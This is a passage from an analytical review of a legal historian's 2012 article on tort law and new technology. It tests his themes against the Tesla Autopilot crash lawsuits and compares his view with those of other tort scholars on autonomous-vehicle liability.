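This is the hardest of Graham's themes to prove, since a shortage of lawsuits has many possible causes. The product may have few users or injure few people. Companies may also settle early and quietly, which leaves no judicial opinion for a historian to find. Marchant and Lindor found no reported injury suits over autonomous vehicles in 2012 because nobody could buy one. To show that uncertainty was holding claims back, a researcher would need to count injuries as well as lawsuits, then see whether lawsuits rose by more than injuries did after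 a first successful suit.

The theme is also in tension with the one about first cases. If lawyers avoid doubtful claims, the earliest suits will tend to resemble older ones, which would help explain why first cases are untypical. But an early rule may then last mainly because nobody has paid to challenge it, and a single well-funded plaintiff could overturn it.

### Autonomous vehicles and Graham's other work

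Despite the article's title, all the technologies Graham named in his abstract are older. He summarized the article there as an account of five recurring themes, and he did not predict who would pay for a driverless crash or propose a rule. The themes are most useful to judges as cautions. For example, the first case about a driverless car to reach a court may be unusual, so a narrow decision might do less harm than a broad rule.

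The article came four years after *Why Torts Die* and before Graham's work on strict products liability and on how doctrines spread. In all four works, he compared many episodes and paid as much attention to the people bringing the lawsuits as to the judges deciding them. The article's theme of scarce claims resembles his later populist history, in which organized trial lawyers made product cases easier to bring. Its theme of first cases resembles his later suggestion that strict liability ended up in tort instead of contract because of the order of events. The dates alone don't show that one article led to another.

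Pearl (2019), in *Hands Off the Wheel*, wrote that no legal scholar had yet explored the change from horses to cars at any length. Graham had used the early car cases in his 2012 article, but only as one set of examples among several. That article appears to be his only publication on liability for autonomous machines or artificial intelligence.

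## Have later cases and research borne out his account?

The 2012 article is the only work on automated driving that Graham wrote alone, but he returned to the subject four years later with two Santa Clara colleagues. *A Look at the Legal Environment for Driverless Vehicles* (Glancy, Peterson and Graham, 2016), published by the National Academies, explained to state highway agencies how existing law might apply to such vehicles. Its liability chapter cited the 2012 article and used that article's themes to forecast which lawsuits would come and in what order. This forecast is easier to test than the themes.

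Graham and his co-authors expected few lawsuits over self-driving vehicles at first. Most would accuse the vehicle's user of carelessness, for example in switching on the self-driving mode where it was unsafe. Injured people would also sue manufacturers for failing to warn users, but detailed legal challenges to the software would come only once lawyers could compare one program with another. Crash lawsuits of all kinds would eventually become rarer, and a no-fault scheme might replace some of them. They also thought that the few early cases might be "unrealistically important", and that manufacturers might ask legislatures for protection.

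The best-known lawsuits since then concern Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, so they offer evidence about only the first stage of the forecast. The cases weren't brought or decided to test Graham's themes, so any connection between them is an inference.

### The lawsuits over Autopilot

In March 2018 Walter Huang was killed when his Tesla hit a concrete barrier on a highway in the San Francisco Bay Area. There was evidence that he had been playing a video game on his phone. His family sued in 2019, arguing that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do. Tesla settled in April 2024, the day before the trial was due to start. Fortune (2024) could not find the amount in the court documents.

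Tesla won two jury trials in California in 2023. The first involved a Model S that swerved into a curb and injured its driver. Jurors said afterwards that they blamed the driver's distraction because Tesla had warned drivers about the system, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The other case was the first trial over a death blamed on Autopilot. The jury awarded nothing to two passengers who survived the crash with serious injuries and who had sought $400 million, according to Fortune (2023).

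The result was different in Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving through Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026). McGee settled with the victims' side before trial. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles.

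In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests the verdict should warn Tesla that blaming the driver may not work with juries. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

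Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The attorneys general of all three states want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Ifeng Technology (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news site. That limit would bring the punitive damages below $130 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

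After the verdict, Tesla quickly settled two California lawsuits over fatal crashes (FreightWaves, *Tesla settles two California Autopilot suits after recent Florida loss*). In March 2026 it settled with the family of Jeremy Banner, whose Model 3 had driven into a tractor-trailer in 2019 (Sri, *Tesla Settles 2019 Model 3 Autopilot Crash Lawsuit Days Before Separate Trial*). By the summer, Electrek had counted six settlements since the verdict.

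### Are the first cases unusual, and will their rules last?

In all these crashes, someone at the wheel was supposed to watch the road, so the Miami jury could put two-thirds of the blame on McGee. If a driverless taxi crashed, a jury would have to assign that share to one or more other people or companies. If driverless taxis become the usual kind of automated vehicle, the Autopilot cases may look as unusual as the early car cases about frightened horses. The first half of Graham's theme therefore looks sound.

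It is too early to judge the second half, that rules from the first cases last. Neither a jury verdict nor a settlement creates a rule for later cases, but the Eleventh Circuit could create one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) has asked it not to make carmakers liable for leaving out safety features that are not standard in the industry. A decision on that point could affect vehicles very different from a 2019 Model S, although state courts would not have to follow it.

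Courts can abandon even a long-lived rule once the facts behind it change. Calo (2019), in *Commuting to Mars*, gives an example from Washington State. In 1928 the state's supreme court found that a county had not been negligent in failing to build guardrails strong enough to stop a car, and not just a horse-drawn cart. That decision depended on the cost of guardrails, and it protected road builders for a generation. Forty years later, the same court sent a similar claim against a railway to a jury, reasoning that materials had become stronger and cheaper.

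So far the Florida case has probably had more influence through the size of its verdict than through any legal rule. After refusing to pay $60 million and then losing $243 million, Tesla has a strong reason to settle the next case. The verdict can't fully explain Tesla's settlements, though, because the company settled with Huang's family before it had lost a trial over Autopilot.

The case has also drawn the kind of political attention that Graham and his co-authors expected. A bill in the Florida Senate would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again, according to Electrek. In court, the three attorneys general make the related argument that excessive punitive damages discourage useful inventions.

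### Did the claims come slowly?

Tesla had been selling semi-autonomous driving for about eight years when it won the two trials in 2023, and for about ten when it lost in Miami. These gaps are weak support for Graham's prediction that claims over a new technology will be scarce for a long time, because much of the delay came after people had sued. Huang's family, for example, sued about a year after his death. The time such cases then spent in the courts isn't evidence that the plaintiffs or their lawyers were unsure whether to sue.

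Graham and his co-authors had foreseen that cars might be an exception. They pointed out in the National Academies report that Americans already see a car crash as a possible reason to make a claim. Automated vehicles also record data that could help a lawyer find a defect, and in some states a lawyer could use a later software fix as evidence that the old version was faulty. Someone hurt by a less familiar kind of machine would have none of these advantages.

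The lawsuits that followed the Florida verdict are better evidence for the theme. Electrek wrote that Tesla's loss had opened the "floodgates" to more lawsuits, and later put the total claimed against the company at up to $14.5 billion. Such an increase would be consistent with lawyers having waited for a first win. However, the number of Teslas on the road had also been growing, so the verdict may explain only part of the increase. Electrek's articles also mix reporting with sharp criticism of the company.

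### Early users and their claims

Graham expected early users of a technology to have more trouble than later users recognizing and winning claims. The first 2023 trial fits this, because the jurors thought Tesla's warnings had made the driver responsible. In Florida, by contrast, the victims had never chosen to use Autopilot, and their side won. But the passengers in the second 2023 trial hadn't been driving either, and they lost. With so few verdicts, the difference between users and bystanders could easily be chance.

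Drivers and their families have since found a more promising argument in misrepresentation. Genesis Mendoza Martinez died in February 2023 when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire truck parked across a California interstate. The plaintiffs, who included his injured brother, argued that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had led him to trust the system too much. In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria allowed their misrepresentation claims to go ahead and found the name "Autopilot" to be "plausibly misleading", according to Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*.

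Under this theory, a driver's misplaced trust is part of the case against the manufacturer, whereas the 2023 jurors had treated distraction as the driver's own fault. The theory would make it easier for later users to recover damages, as Graham predicted. Tesla settled the case in 2026, so no jury decided whether the argument was right.

Some early buyers who have not crashed are suing Tesla, accusing it of false promises about its "self-driving" cars, and a court has let them sue as a class. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that in 2026 Tesla asked a federal appeals court to break up the classes, arguing that there is no proof that every member saw the statement at issue on its website. These buyers recognized that they might have a claim, but they are suing over what they paid for, which is easier to recognize than a hidden defect that caused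 an injury.

### Is a self-driving car like a horse?

Scholars have compared autonomous vehicles to elevators, autopilots and human beings. David King (2017) prefers to compare them to horses. In *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, he argues that both can perceive the world, misunderstand it and do something dangerous as a result. A horse may mistake a flapping tarpaulin for a threat and bolt into traffic, and a car's software might mistake one for a solid obstacle and brake suddenly on a highway.

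Graham warned about analogies based on similarities of form. King mostly avoids that mistake, since he compares how cars and horses behave rather than how they look. His analogy may still become less apt over time. A rider can learn that a particular horse is nervous, but a car's owner can't easily learn how its software tends to behave, and an update may change that behavior overnight. A rider also learns little about other horses from one nervous horse, while a software fault may be present in every car of the same model.

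The biggest difference between a horse and an automated vehicle is that the vehicle has a designer. Graham and his co-authors expected liability to move from drivers toward manufacturers, and old cases about horses can't help a court decide whether a manufacturer should have chosen a better design. They are more useful for deciding what an owner or passenger should have done, but that question will matter less as vehicles take over more of the driving.

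The courts in the Autopilot cases have used a less exotic comparison, to an ordinary car with a careless driver. It works well enough while there is a driver to blame. Because it comes so naturally, courts are more likely to keep using it than King's comparison in cases where it no longer fits.

### How judges see the risk

Graham argued that courts find it hard to separate a new technology's unreasonable risks from its benefits. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2021) provides some experimental evidence on how judges see the risks. The 933 trial judges in the study assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one, and they rated injuries caused by the self-driving vehicle as more serious.

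The second result is more troubling, because a broken leg is no worse when a computer was steering. A lawyer might defend the first result with Justice Traynor's reasons for strict liability. Rachlinski and Wistrich connect the results to a "naturalness bias", a tendency to disfavor injuries that come from artificial sources.

The problem Graham described was largely a lack of information, whereas this bias might lead a judge to the wrong answer even with perfect information. The two problems could make each other worse, since a judge with few reliable crash figures has less evidence to correct a first reaction. But juries sided with Tesla twice in 2023, so a dislike of machines evidently doesn't decide every case.

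The Florida appeal comes closer to Graham's point. If a court can't require a safety feature until it is standard in the industry, the first companies to sell a technology help set the standard they are judged by. But if the court can require it earlier, jurors may have to estimate the benefits and costs of a feature that few cars have.

### Three other accounts of tort law and technology

Donald Gifford gives technology a much larger role than Graham does. In *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, Gifford (2018) argues that waves of technological change explain the most important transformations of American tort law. In his account, railroads and factory machines caused so many severe injuries in the nineteenth century that negligence replaced strict liability. Later technology led to workers' compensation, which pays injured employees limited benefits regardless of fault.

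He thinks four factors shape how a new technology changes the law: how often it injures people, how badly it injures them, how hard their claims are to prove, and how useful it is to society. Together, these factors push the law toward strict liability, negligence, or no-fault payments with limited damages. For autonomous vehicles, he expects a scheme like workers' compensation, in which victims would not have to prove who caused the crash.

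Graham would accept much of this, since he also writes about difficult proof and perceived benefits. He and his co-authors also thought that no-fault insurance might suit driverless vehicles better than it had suited ordinary cars. But he usually attributes legal change to litigants, lawyers, lawmakers and the order of events, whereas Gifford treats many of those factors as consequences of the technology.

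The history of no-fault car insurance supports Graham on this point. Americans in every state drove much the same cars, but only some states adopted no-fault laws in the 1960s and 1970s, and a few later repealed them. In the National Academies report, Graham and his co-authors attributed the movement's decline partly to opposition from plaintiffs' lawyers and to disappointing early results. Gifford can reply that insurers now settle routine car claims by formula in other states too, with results that resemble no-fault, but technology alone still doesn't explain why the formal law differed from state to state.

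James Henderson is more interested in whether tort law discourages invention. In *Tort vs. Technology*, he argues that American law already leaves plenty of room for disruptive innovations, which replace an existing technology instead of improving it. Courts generally don't make companies pay for dangers that nobody could have known about. They also refuse to call a whole category of product defective, even one as risky as trampolines or tobacco.

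Henderson and Graham partly describe the same rules from opposite perspectives. Henderson thinks the rule on unknowable dangers gives inventors room to innovate, and that same rule defeated the Taser claims. Henderson sees such rules as a settled feature of tort law, but Graham expects judges and lawyers to have trouble applying even settled rules to a new machine. The $243 million verdict shows that a company can face very large damages under existing rules. It doesn't refute Henderson, because a manufacturer can foresee that a driver may trust Autopilot too much and look away.

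Ryan Calo questioned the timing of Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin's proposal for a national fund, paid for by manufacturers, to compensate people injured by automated vehicles. The fund would replace ordinary tort claims for those injuries once automated vehicles made up about a quarter of all registered vehicles. Calo thought the plan sensible if people went on using cars as they do now, but he doubted that they would. Companies such as Waymo were planning to run fleets instead of selling cars to individuals, and a rider's relationship with a fleet differs from a buyer's with a manufacturer.

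He also recalled that in the 1990s the federal government had expected the intelligence for automated driving to be built into the road. A liability system designed for that technology would have been little use for today's vehicles. Graham and his co-authors similarly warned in 2016 that early regulation of any kind might miss its target and be hard to amend. *Legal Considerations for Driverless Vehicles* (Marflak, 2017) reprints the passage. Their own forecast shows the risk, because they assumed that companies would sell advanced driverless vehicles to consumers on a large scale. If fleets dominate instead, the early wave of lawsuits against careless users may be much smaller than they expected.

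Calo doesn't cite Graham, and Gifford and Henderson don't cite him when they introduce their own arguments. Gifford writes that no other tort scholar or legal historian had comprehensively traced how technological change altered tort law. That is fair to Graham if "comprehensively" is read strictly, since his 2012 article isn't a complete history. No work from 2025 or 2026 on vehicles or other AI systems appears to build on that article, and its most direct successor is still the report that Graham helped write.
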